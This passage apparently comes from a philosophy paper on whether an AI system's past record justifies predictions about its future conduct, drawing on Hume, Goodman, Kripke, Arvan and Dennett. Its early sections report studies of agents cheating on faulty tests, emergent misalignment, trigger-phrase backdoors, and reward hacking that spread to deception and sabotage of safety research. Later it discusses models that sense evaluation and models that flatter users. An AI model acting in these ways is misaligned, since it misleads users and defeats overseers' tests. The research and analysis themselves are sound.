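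Cheating on one problem also did not always lead to cheating on the next. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30 percent of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is too early to say how far the results extend to other work.

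### Narrow training with wide effects

In Vaid's experiments the agents' surroundings changed while the models stayed the same. Developers also change the models by training them further, which can alter the causal basis of everything the models do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable.

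The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. It gave alarming answers to a selection of open questions about 20 percent of the time. These included statements that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

After the new training, GPT-4o's earlier record would no longer have supported predictions about its behaviour, and few people would have known this. Someone who heard about the training might have predicted more bad code, but probably not praise for dictators. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers how surprising they would find each result on a list of possible ones, and they found the real results very surprising.

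The bad conduct spread from insecure code to hostile answers about humanity, so something in the network connected the two, and the model's behaviour was more consistent across subjects than people expected. This counts against reading the result as support for premise 3, even though training on one subject ended the model's good conduct on many. In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples said that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, and the same code did not make the model hostile elsewhere. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its users in the original examples and helping them in the comparison.

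Later studies found similar effects from other kinds of narrow training. In one, which Vaid cites, models trained to exploit flaws in the grading of harmless tasks also misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with grading. In another, researchers at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When they told a second model during training that cheating was acceptable, it also cheated, but most of the wider misconduct didn't develop, so counting cheats alone would not have distinguished the two models.

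Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its answers on other subjects were usually unobjectionable without the phrase and often hostile with it. Ordinary testing of any length would have given this model a good record, because testers would have had no reason to type the phrase.

Looking inside the network can help here. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity, which they associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. Artificially strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They also found that training on a few hundred examples of good answers reversed most of the misalignment. By monitoring this pattern after each round of training, a developer might notice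 trouble before any user did. Without such a tool, the developer would have to repeat the behavioural tests after each round, including tests on subjects that the new training did not cover.

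## Why any finite record fits many rules

According to premise 4 of the argument from understanding, a track record gives no reason to expect any particular later conduct unless something carries the conduct over. As a claim about the system itself, this is hard to dispute. If nothing about a system stayed the same from one day to the next, yesterday's answers would be no guide to today's. But an observer rarely knows in advance whether something carries the conduct over, and the track record can help them find out.

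Suppose an unfamiliar device answers yes-or-no questions. An observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has some regular way of getting them right and a 99 percent chance that it answers at random. It then gets 20 right in a row. A random device would manage this about once in a million attempts, so the odds that the device has a regular method rise from 1 to 99 to

(1 / 99) × 2²⁰ ≈ 10,600 to 1.

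The observer can now be almost certain that something makes the device's past behaviour continue in new cases, without knowing what it is or whether the device understands the questions.

A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why a method that has worked 20 times should work again. Perhaps the device's method is to answer 20 questions correctly and then give wrong answers. Philosophers have worked on versions of this doubt for almost 300 years, and anyone who wants premise 4 to rule out predictions about mimics will probably need one of those versions.

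### Hume's problem of induction

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies us in expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow because it has done so before. The inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. We can't prove this by logic, because we can imagine without contradiction that bread stops being nourishing. We can't prove it from experience either, because using past experience to predict the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit, and he didn't suggest that they should stop.

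Knowing how something works doesn't solve Hume's problem. If we learned exactly how the body digests bread, we could still ask why digestion should work that way tomorrow. Likewise, an observer who knows that Ruth understands pharmacology has to assume that she will still understand it next week and use what she knows. Hume thought that we predict people and objects by the same kind of reasoning. He describes a prisoner who would sooner try to break through the walls than change the jailer's mind, because he has learned to expect the jailer to be as firm as the walls. If premise 4 depends on Hume's problem, it counts against predicting Ruth as much as against predicting Paul.

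The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify induction without assuming that nature is uniform. As Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, explain, his approach requires a forecaster who learns from the errors of every available method of prediction. The forecaster's regret is the gap between their own errors and those of whichever method turns out to have been best. One standard procedure averages the forecasts of *N* methods, giving more weight to those that have done well. If errors range from 0 to 1, its average regret after *T* predictions is at most

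√(ln *N* / (2*T*)),

whatever the world does. With ten methods and 1,000 predictions, the limit is about 0.034. A forecaster who follows this procedure will come to rely on induction if induction does better than its rivals.

The guarantee is only relative, since all the methods might do badly. It also assumes a long series of predictions with a chance to learn from each, so it is little help to someone worried about a single disaster. But it holds whether or not the thing being forecast understands anything.

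### Grue and quus

Even if we assume that some past regularities will continue, we still have to decide which ones. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946, and in the 1950s he restated it with an invented word, "grue". Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define it as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter". Every emerald examined so far fits the statement that emeralds are grue just as well as the statement that they are green. The two statements differ only on what colour emeralds will be from 2030. Goodman wanted to know what distinguishes the generalisations that scientists can legitimately use for prediction from the ones they can't. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that this question does not simply repeat Hume's doubts about the future.

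The date in grue's definition doesn't make grue more complicated than green, because which of the two needs a date depends on the words we start with. Goodman imagined people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue until 2030 and green thereafter. These people would find green more complicated, since they would define a green thing as one that is grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. Goodman's solution was to prefer the terms that people have used in many past predictions. That describes what we do quite well, but it is hard to see why our habits of speech should be a guide to the colour of emeralds after 2030.

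In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, applied a similar doubt to the meaning of words. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, give a version with the sum 68 + 57. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. They work out the new sum and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which works as follows:

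*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

The person's past sums all fit both addition and quus. For 20 and 30, for instance, both rules give 50. But for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and nothing in the past sums shows which rule the person meant.

The person could reply that they learned to add by combining two heaps of marbles and counting the result. Kripke's sceptic then asks how they know that "count" didn't mean "quount", an operation that matches counting for every heap they have counted before but gives 5 for this one. They learned "count" from a finite number of examples too, so explaining one rule by another never removes the doubt.

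Saying that the person has a disposition to add doesn't help because, as Barman and colleagues point out, the sceptic will ask how anyone knows that it isn't a disposition to follow quus. Kripke's own answer was that 125 is correct because other speakers would correct anyone who said 5. Barman and colleagues think this answer works less well for a language model taking a test, because the test is a fixed record of past judgements and no community corrects the model as it goes along.

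Kripke mainly asked what makes 125 the right answer, whereas a forecaster only wants to know which answer the person will give. Someone with a settled habit of following quus would get 68 + 57 wrong but would be predictable. Still, the example is a problem for the argument from understanding, because Kripke's person understands addition as well as anyone does. If a finite record can't show which rule a mimic is following, it can't show which rule this person is following either.

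### Arvan's time-limited rules

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has used these puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably align a language model (make it behave according to human values). His paper, listed on PhilArchive as *‘Interpretability’ and ‘Alignment’ are Fool’s Errands*, appeared in AI & Society.

Arvan argues that language models are so complex that researchers can't simply read off what a model has learned. They have to infer it, largely from the model's outputs and the activity in its network, and all of this evidence comes from a limited period and a limited range of situations. For any aligned rule that fits the evidence, other rules match it up to some moment and then depart from it. Since there are endless possible moments and endless ways to depart, Arvan holds that the misaligned rules that fit the evidence infinitely outnumber the aligned ones. He concludes that, however much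 evidence researchers collect, they can never reliably infer that a model has learned any particular rule, and misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

Arvan gives an example in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025. One rule is to tell humans the truth. Another is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. No AI system took power that night, so both rules will always require telling the truth, but Arvan could make the same point with a later date. He adds that no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because researchers can only simulate such conditions.

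This would support premise 4, but the reasoning applies whether or not the system understands. A model with a perfect grasp of human values would also have a finite record, and infinitely many time-limited rules would fit that record. A defender of the argument from understanding who relies on Arvan therefore has to give up the contrast between mimics and systems that understand.

### Gravity and other people

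Arvan's reasoning would also rule out predictions that nobody doubts. The evidence that dropped objects fall fits equally well with the rule that they fall until 2030 and then rise. There is a similar rule for every later date, but only one rule says that objects will always fall. Engineers still design bridges on the assumption that gravity will continue. Similarly, everything we know about Ruth fits the rule that she gives honest advice until her fiftieth birthday and then starts poisoning people.

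Arvan's own recommendations face the same problem. In the Scientific American essay, he argues that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that encourage good conduct and deter bad. But to deter a system, we have to predict that it will respond to penalties. Any record of it responding to them also fits endless rules under which it stops responding next week. So if the number of such rules makes safety testing useless, deterrence is useless for the same reason.

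These comparisons suggest that something is wrong with the argument, though they don't identify the mistake.

### Counting rules and weighing them

The mistake is to infer how probable misaligned rules are from how many there are. Suppose a system will face ten questions and can answer each one well or badly. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of good and bad answers. A forecaster gives them all the same probability, then sees the system answer the first nine questions well. Two patterns remain, one with a good tenth answer and one with a bad one, so the forecaster gives the system a 50 percent chance of answering the last question well, the same as before it had answered any. If there were a million questions and the system had answered the first 999,999 well, the chance would still be 50 percent.

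A forecaster who gives every pattern equal weight assumes from the start that experience can teach nothing about what comes next. The resulting pessimism comes from this weighting, and would apply equally to predicting that a dropped apple will fall.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, similarly argues that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, which roughly means that a policy chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. But a point chosen at random on a number line also has no chance of being a whole number, and counting sheep always gives a whole number. Developers don't choose policies at random either, so their chance of getting a safe one depends on how training works.

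The usual alternative is to give complicated rules less weight. Suppose a forecaster halves a rule's weight for every extra bit, or binary digit, that it takes to write the rule down. Let the rule "tell the truth" have weight *w*. If it takes ten more bits to say that the system will switch to lying on some date, all the switching rules together get *w*/1,024. The forecaster can divide this among the possible dates by giving half to the first day, a quarter to the second, and so on:

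(*w* / 1,024) × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = *w* / 1,024.

There are infinitely many switching rules, but together they are only about a thousandth as probable as the honest rule. The ten-bit penalty is only for illustration, and a forecaster would need some reason to apply such a penalty to a real system.

Training may favour simple functions among the many that fit the same examples. The network that learned to add around a circle replaced its memorised sums with a compact procedure, even though the memorised sums already fitted every training example. Its training method encouraged this by penalising large weights. A network that answered truthfully only until a certain date would need extra machinery to detect the date and change its answers. There is no obvious reason why training would produce that machinery if it never improves an answer.

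A finished model has fixed settings and no clock of its own, so the date can affect its answers only if something in its input reveals it, such as a news story or a line stating today's date. A rule that changes the model's behaviour in 2031 is therefore a rule about inputs that suggest it is 2031, and testers can supply those inputs now. The model might detect that the inputs are fake, but it would then be following a more elaborate rule than one that simply changes its behaviour on a set date.

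### When a simple rule is the wrong one

A defender of Arvan can reply that language models differ from gravity. Simple laws have worked very well in physics, but a trained network results from an enormous number of small adjustments, and the rules it learns most easily may not look simple to us.

In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, a neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training picture. One rule that fits these pictures is to identify the animal correctly. Another is to identify it correctly when that pixel is red and swap the two answers when it is yellow. A network could represent either rule almost equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a practical network to learn the second rule, but the classic theorems about machine learning can't exclude it, because they assume that later examples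 come from the same source as the training examples.

Aaronson and colleagues suggest preferring sparse rules, which depend on as few features as possible. The rule that emeralds are green ignores the date, whereas the grue rule needs both the date and the kind of stone. They prove that a sparse rule which fits enough training examples will usually go on working in new conditions. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to

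(*d* + *k* log *n*) / *ε*,

where *n* is the number of features, *k* is the number that a rule may use, *d* measures how flexible the rules are, and *ε* is the error rate that we are willing to accept. Because *n* appears only in a logarithm, going from a thousand features to a million merely doubles the second term.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the features used by either the learned rule or the correct one are distributed in the new conditions as they were in training, though everything else may change completely. If the learned rule uses the corner pixel and that pixel turns yellow, the guarantee no longer holds. Testers face a similar problem with any feature that never varies in their tests, as Vaid's agents showed when they first saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

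A preference for sparse rules doesn't fully answer Goodman, because the number of features in a rule depends on which features we start with. For someone who started with grue and bleen, the ordinary rule about green would need two features. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of their result that still holds after replacing the original features with certain mixtures of them. But they assume that a learner observes the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds, and a network's features may differ from ours.

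Some wrong rules are simple even in our terms. Clever Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's head moved, which is a much simpler rule than arithmetic, so anyone judging by simplicity alone would have guessed correctly that the horse wasn't doing sums. A language model that developers reward for pleasing answers might learn to please whoever is judging it, and that rule is no more complicated than honesty. Preferring simplicity therefore rules out most of Arvan's arbitrary switches but leaves some serious rivals. Testers have a reasonable chance of telling these rivals apart, because they can often think of a case in which two simple rules would lead to different conduct, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from the horse.

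Real networks sometimes compute something rather like quus. Barman and colleagues report that networks trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should stay accurate or get worse only gradually. They also examined six ways of helping networks with longer sums. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none eliminated the collapse. The result doesn't apply directly to leading language models, which can write a short program to do the sum.

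This supports the reply on Arvan's behalf, since training produced networks that followed something other than the simple rule of addition. But the networks' accuracy collapsed beyond the lengths they had trained on, so the point of failure wasn't arbitrary, as it is when quus changes at 57. An observer who knew those lengths would have had good reason to distrust the networks on longer sums.

### The symmetry objection

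A defender of premise 4 could accept that countless rules also fit Ruth's record, but argue that her understanding entitles us to ignore the strange ones. We expect her to give good advice about next year's drugs because she understands pharmacology.

The symmetry objection starts with our evidence that Ruth understands her subject. We have heard her answer questions, explain her answers and perhaps correct a colleague. This finite record would also fit someone who had memorised a reply to everything anyone had asked so far. When we conclude that Ruth understands, we already expect her to cope with questions she hasn't heard. We have to go beyond the record to credit her with understanding, so her understanding can't be what first entitles us to go beyond it. If we can do that for Ruth, anyone who says we can never do it for a mimic needs some further reason.

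Even if the objection is right, understanding is still useful for prediction. A doctor infers a disease from a patient's symptoms, then uses knowledge of the disease to predict further symptoms. In the same way, once we have good evidence that Ruth understands pharmacology, we can predict things about her that we couldn't by extending the pattern of her past answers.

The most promising reason to treat people and AI systems differently here is shared human biology. *Concept Alignment* (2024) asks whether we can make the same assumptions about an AI system's words as we make about another person's. It uses W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist trying to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means by "gavagai". All the linguist's evidence fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". *Concept Alignment* argues that we should base judgements of mutual understanding on a shared conceptual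 structure, since linguistic performance alone can't settle them. Before Ruth says anything, we have some reason to expect that she shares our conceptual structure, because she has a human brain and grew up among people.

This does justify some extra confidence about people. We know roughly how much a person can memorise, for example, so if Ruth answers tens of thousands of varied questions correctly, we can rule out a memorised list, which would be harder to do for a computer.

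But Paul is human too, so shared biology can't be what makes Ruth predictable and Paul unpredictable. It even helps us predict Paul, because we know that people forget parts of a long list when they stop practising, and that they often bluff or ask for help when they don't know an answer. A forecaster can use these facts without supposing that Paul understands pharmacology.

Our knowledge of human biology also rests on induction. Scientists have examined some people's brains and behaviour, and we assume that Ruth resembles those people. We can reason the same way about language models. Two copies of a model with identical settings are more alike than any two people, so thousands of conversations with one copy are good evidence about the other. Because of biology, we start with more evidence about people than about mimics, which supports the weak conclusion, but the same kind of evidence is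 available for both.

Looking inside a system might help us choose between rules that fit its record equally well, but it is hard to do this without relying on behaviour. Grzankowski (2024) argues that judging a model's intelligence from its behaviour alone is a mistake, because how the model carries out its processes matters. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that attempts to find beliefs or desires in a network's inner patterns are too fragile and need a basis in behaviour. Even with the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, researchers relied on the model's answers to show that the pattern made a difference.

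Evidence about a system's internals can still exclude many rules that fit its past behaviour, especially when it shows what causes a disposition. For example, a network that can't detect a trigger can't respond to it. But researchers can examine a network on only a finite number of inputs, and they have to extend what they find to the rest. If extending a finite record always required establishing understanding first, researchers couldn't use this evidence to establish understanding either.

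### What 3,000 successful trials can show

A forecaster can often make a useful prediction without working out which rule a system follows. Suppose testers choose 3,000 cases at random from the kind that a system will meet, and it handles all of them correctly. If *p* is the system's true failure rate, the chance of such a perfect run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

When *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent, and when *p* is higher, the chance is lower. Statisticians therefore give 0.1 percent as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. More generally, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

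The calculation doesn't depend on how many rules fit the record. Whatever rule the system follows, even one as strange as quus, it will fail in some proportion of the cases it meets. If that proportion is much above 0.1 percent, 3,000 random cases will probably include at least one failure. The same reasoning works for Ruth, Paul, Clever Hans and a vending machine, so it doesn't require any assumption about understanding.

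The 95 percent describes how often testers would see a failure if the rate were at the bound. To get from there to the probability of the next failure, a forecaster needs a starting assumption. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all possible rates as equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, the chance that the next case will be a failure is

1 / (*n* + 2),

or about 0.03 percent after 3,000 successes. Laplace used the method to calculate the chance that the sun would rise the next day. Giving equal weight to every rate makes a long record very informative, while giving equal weight to every pattern of answers makes it worthless. Neither starting point is neutral, but only Laplace's allows a forecaster to learn from experience.

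An upper bound on the failure rate is much weaker than a guarantee that the system will never fail. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) counts a system as aligned only if it behaves acceptably on every possible input, so a single failure outside the tested cases makes it misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that no general procedure can certify a system for open-ended use, but allows that people may be able to verify more restricted systems. If Paul's telephone line accepted only 3,000 listed questions, for example, testers could check his reply to every one. Even a low failure rate matters when a system is used very widely. At 0.1 percent, ten million calls would produce 10,000 bad answers.

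The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 100 questions in 30 wordings each, they have 3,000 trials. But if the system always treats different wordings of a question alike, only 100 of those trials are independent, and the bound is 3 percent. The system must also stay the same, so testers have to start again after any further training. And it must behave in tests as it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't identify a system's underlying alignment if the system can tell when someone is evaluating it.

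The hardest assumption to satisfy is that later cases come from the same distribution as the tests, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up in the same proportions. Testers can't draw a random sample from next year, so this is where Hume's problem returns. Suppose 1 percent of later cases are of a kind that the testers never tried. The trials provide no bound for these cases, so a cautious forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the system fails on all of them. The bound for the whole mixture is then

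0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%.

The untested cases contribute about ten times as much to this figure as all the tested ones, so more trials of the familiar kind do little to reduce it.

| Trials without a failure | Bound if no later cases are of an untested kind | Bound if 1% are | Bound if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.01% |

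Testers who have already run 3,000 trials could run another 27,000 of the same sort and lower the bound only from 1.1 to 1.01 percent. Running 300 successful trials of the new kind instead would lower it to about 0.11 percent, but that figure depends on two bounds, and the confidence that both are correct would be at least 90 percent, not 95. The testers would also need to know what the new kind of case was.

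Later cases can also be of a familiar kind but more common than they were in the tests. Aaronson and colleagues measure this with the worst-case ratio of how often something happened in training to how often it happens later. We can apply the same idea to tests. If failures are at most ten times as common in later use as in testing, the bound after 3,000 successful trials rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If the later failures come from cases that never occurred in testing, the ratio is zero and the trials give no bound.

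A fault in Intel's Pentium processor shows how much this can matter. In 1994 users discovered that the chip sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, because a few entries were missing from a table it used. Intel calculated that this would happen about once in nine billion divisions if the numbers were random. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, objected that the numbers people put into spreadsheets aren't random, and estimated about one error in 100 million divisions, 90 times Intel's rate. The recall cost Intel 475 million dollars. Since nobody could test every possible division, Intel later turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design.

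Knowing how a system works can similarly help a forecaster when some cases are new. The 1.1 percent bound allows for the possibility that the system fails on every case of the untested kind. Suppose those cases are questions about new drugs, and a supervisor knows that Paul nearly always passes such calls to a pharmacist. If this gives the supervisor good reason to think Paul will mishandle at most 20 percent of them, the bound falls to about 0.3 percent, even though Paul understands nothing about the drugs.

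## Predicting a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it

The supervisor who expects Paul to pass a difficult call to the pharmacist may know nothing about how his memory works. She may reason only that he wants to avoid giving dangerous advice and believes the pharmacist knows more than he does. People routinely predict one another this way. If the method also works on machines, an observer could use a machine's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new circumstances without first deciding whether it understands anything.

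### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way, which Dennett calls the physical stance, is to trace the electricity through its circuits using the laws of physics. This would work in principle but take far too long, although it is the obvious way to predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. Another way, the design stance, is to work out from the program what the computer will do, assuming that nothing breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

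Dennett's third option is the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer supposes that it knows where the pieces are and wants to win, works out its best move, and expects that move. If the computer's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, the player can be fairly confident that the queen will go there, without having seen the program's code.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says that an observer should start by attributing the beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and needs. For beliefs, this means roughly all the truths that matter to the system and that it has had a chance to learn. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. In an example from the 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Most people can predict which way the mouse will go, even if they have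 never studied mice, because they assume it has seen the cat and wants to stay alive.

These predictions are often broad. Dennett accepts that the method cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may be able to predict that the politician will side with the unions. In chess, it usually reduces a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen worth considering.

The predictions are also "precarious", as Dennett puts it, because they assume the system is good at pursuing its goals. Suppose a bug makes a chess program give away its queen whenever its opponent castles on the tenth move. An observer couldn't predict this blunder by asking what a sensible player would do. But an observer who has seen it several times can treat it as a disposition of the kind Ryle described, and predict it from then on. Dennett thinks we sometimes do the same with people whose behaviour keeps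 defying our expectations. We stop asking what would be reasonable for them and rely on how they have responded before.

The chess player can predict the computer's move even if the computer doesn't understand chess. Dennett points out that we reason the same way and expect the same move whether we say the computer has beliefs or just stores information. The intentional stance can therefore support a prediction without settling whether the system understands.

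Predicting a system this way still requires a reason to think that it will keep pursuing its goals competently. We have such a reason for the chess computer because it has a record of good moves and programmers built it to win. We have one for the mouse because natural selection has favoured mice that avoid cats. A well-written program or an inherited instinct could therefore make past competence carry over to future behaviour, as premise 4 requires.

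### When successful prediction counts as belief

In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really has beliefs, and that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. On this kind of view, which philosophers call interpretationism, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how well we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

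One objection is that the method seems to work on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that these attributions don't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to match. Attributing beliefs and goals to the chess computer, however, lets us make predictions we couldn't make in any other way.

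A thermostat is a harder case because an engineer can predict from its wiring when it will turn off the boiler, without saying that it believes the room is warm enough. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He describes an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and sounds. A physiologist might find nothing that these activities share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. In that case, saying that the animal is looking for food unites the activities and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat does only one thing in response to one condition, so it has no varied behaviour for a belief or goal to unite.

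Dennett agrees that a simple thermostat has beliefs only in a very thin sense. Someone could attach the same device to a water tank, and its "belief" that the room is cold would become a belief that the tank is low. But engineers could give it eyes to see people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more of these connections they added, the harder it would be to find anything else the device could be controlling. Dennett thinks its internal states would then represent heat and the room much more definitely, and that humans differ from thermostats in the number and richness of such connections.

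Dennett also defends the reality of these patterns with a story about Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating the movements of particles. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to buy some wine. A human who overhears this can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, which includes the car slowing at a junction to avoid a crash. If the Martians had no idea of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to them. Dennett concludes that they would be missing a real pattern, one that holds despite countless small differences in what the particles do.

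The circularity objection to premise 1 also applies to interpretationism, which holds that having beliefs just means being predictable. But an observer who attributes a belief to a system because of what it did on Monday can still use that belief to predict what it will do on Tuesday, and the prediction could turn out wrong.

Dennett distinguishes the pattern in people's behaviour from a further pattern that may exist inside their brains, in which each belief corresponds to a separate brain state built from parts, much as a sentence is built from words. In 1981 he thought some version of this was probably true but far from certain. Even if it is false, we can still use the beliefs and goals we attribute to Mrs Gardner's husband to predict that he will arrive with a bottle.

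### Internal states and changing prompts

Representationalists, unlike Dennett, hold that to believe there is milk in the fridge, a system must have an internal state that represents this fact and plays the right role in its reasoning and behaviour. We could predict the replies of Block's look-up machine by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, yet nothing inside the machine represents her house or her relatives except as part of a stored reply. A representationalist would probably deny that the machine believes anything, and an interpretationist would find it harder to do so, but both would expect the same replies.

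In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think there is a strong case that language models have such representations. Their evidence includes Othello-GPT and studies in which the relations between a model's representations of colours mirrored the relations between the colours themselves.

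Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions. A small change in the wording of a question can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. They call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, running on the same model, wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

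An observer's prediction depends on which reply is right. Suppose a model criticised a business plan last week, and a different user, who obviously loves the plan, asks about it today. If each conversation produces a separate agent, last week's criticism is only indirect evidence about today's answer. If the model aims to please, the observer should expect praise, and should be more confident the more often the model has agreed with enthusiastic users before.

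Agents built on language models are easier to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. A coding agent may divide a job into steps, write a plan, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several reasons for caution, including that users set the agent's goals and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They conclude that it is still an open question whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. But a goal set by the user can make prediction easier, because an observer can read the instructions instead of inferring the goal from behaviour.

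The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain how language models behave. Programmers usually understand ordinary software from what they designed it to do. That is much harder with a language model, because nobody chose its billions of settings one by one.

### Shanahan's warning

Talking about a machine's beliefs can also lead people to expect too much of it. Shanahan (2022) says in *Talking About Large Language Models* that it is harmless to remark that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody then asks the watch to get it right next time. But language models resemble people so closely in conversation that users may start to take such remarks literally.

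Murray Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both knew the answer. But Bob also knows that he is talking to Alice, knows what she wants to find out, and has many ways to check his answer. BOT can only continue the text it receives with words that are likely to come next. If Alice said that her atlas disagreed, she could predict that Bob would want to see it. Although BOT had answered as well as Bob, she would have no such reason to expect it to check anything.

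Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that in earlier work he was discussing when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He doesn't hold the reductive view, which some readers attributed to him, that language models are nothing but word predictors and so could never have beliefs. He thinks the word fits best when a creature finds something out and changes what it does as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. A system with a camera and a robotic arm could look into the pot and correct its answer, so the word would fit it better.

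Many current systems can look at pictures, search the web and run programs, so by Shanahan's own standard the word "belief" needs fewer qualifications than it did in 2022. His warning is still useful to forecasters, who should ask which predictions a particular attribution supports. A system's correct answer about Burundi, for example, doesn't show that it will check a map when someone disagrees.

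### One hidden degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they do. They asked whether a single number for the strength of a model's belief could predict its responses to many different prompts.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other. They gave the model 16 prompts for every case, using three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision, such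 as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of the decisions formed four groups of three, and the prompts in each group posed the same problem in different ways. In one group, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. The second offered a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. The third said that failing to screen a sick patient was four times as costly as screening a healthy one. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain from the bet is

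4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 20 percent. The costs in the third prompt lead to the same cut-off. A model that thinks the probability is 30 percent should therefore screen the patient in the first and third cases and accept the bet in the second.

Smolin and Wilder first used some of the cases to learn how each kind of response depended on the hidden degree of belief. In other cases, they estimated this number from part of the model's responses and used it to predict the rest. They required a stronger belief to make the matching decision more likely, because without some such restriction a single number could encode any behaviour at all. To predict responses to unfamiliar prompts, they used a formula that we can write as

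odds of acting = *c* × (odds of belief / odds of cut-off)^*β*,

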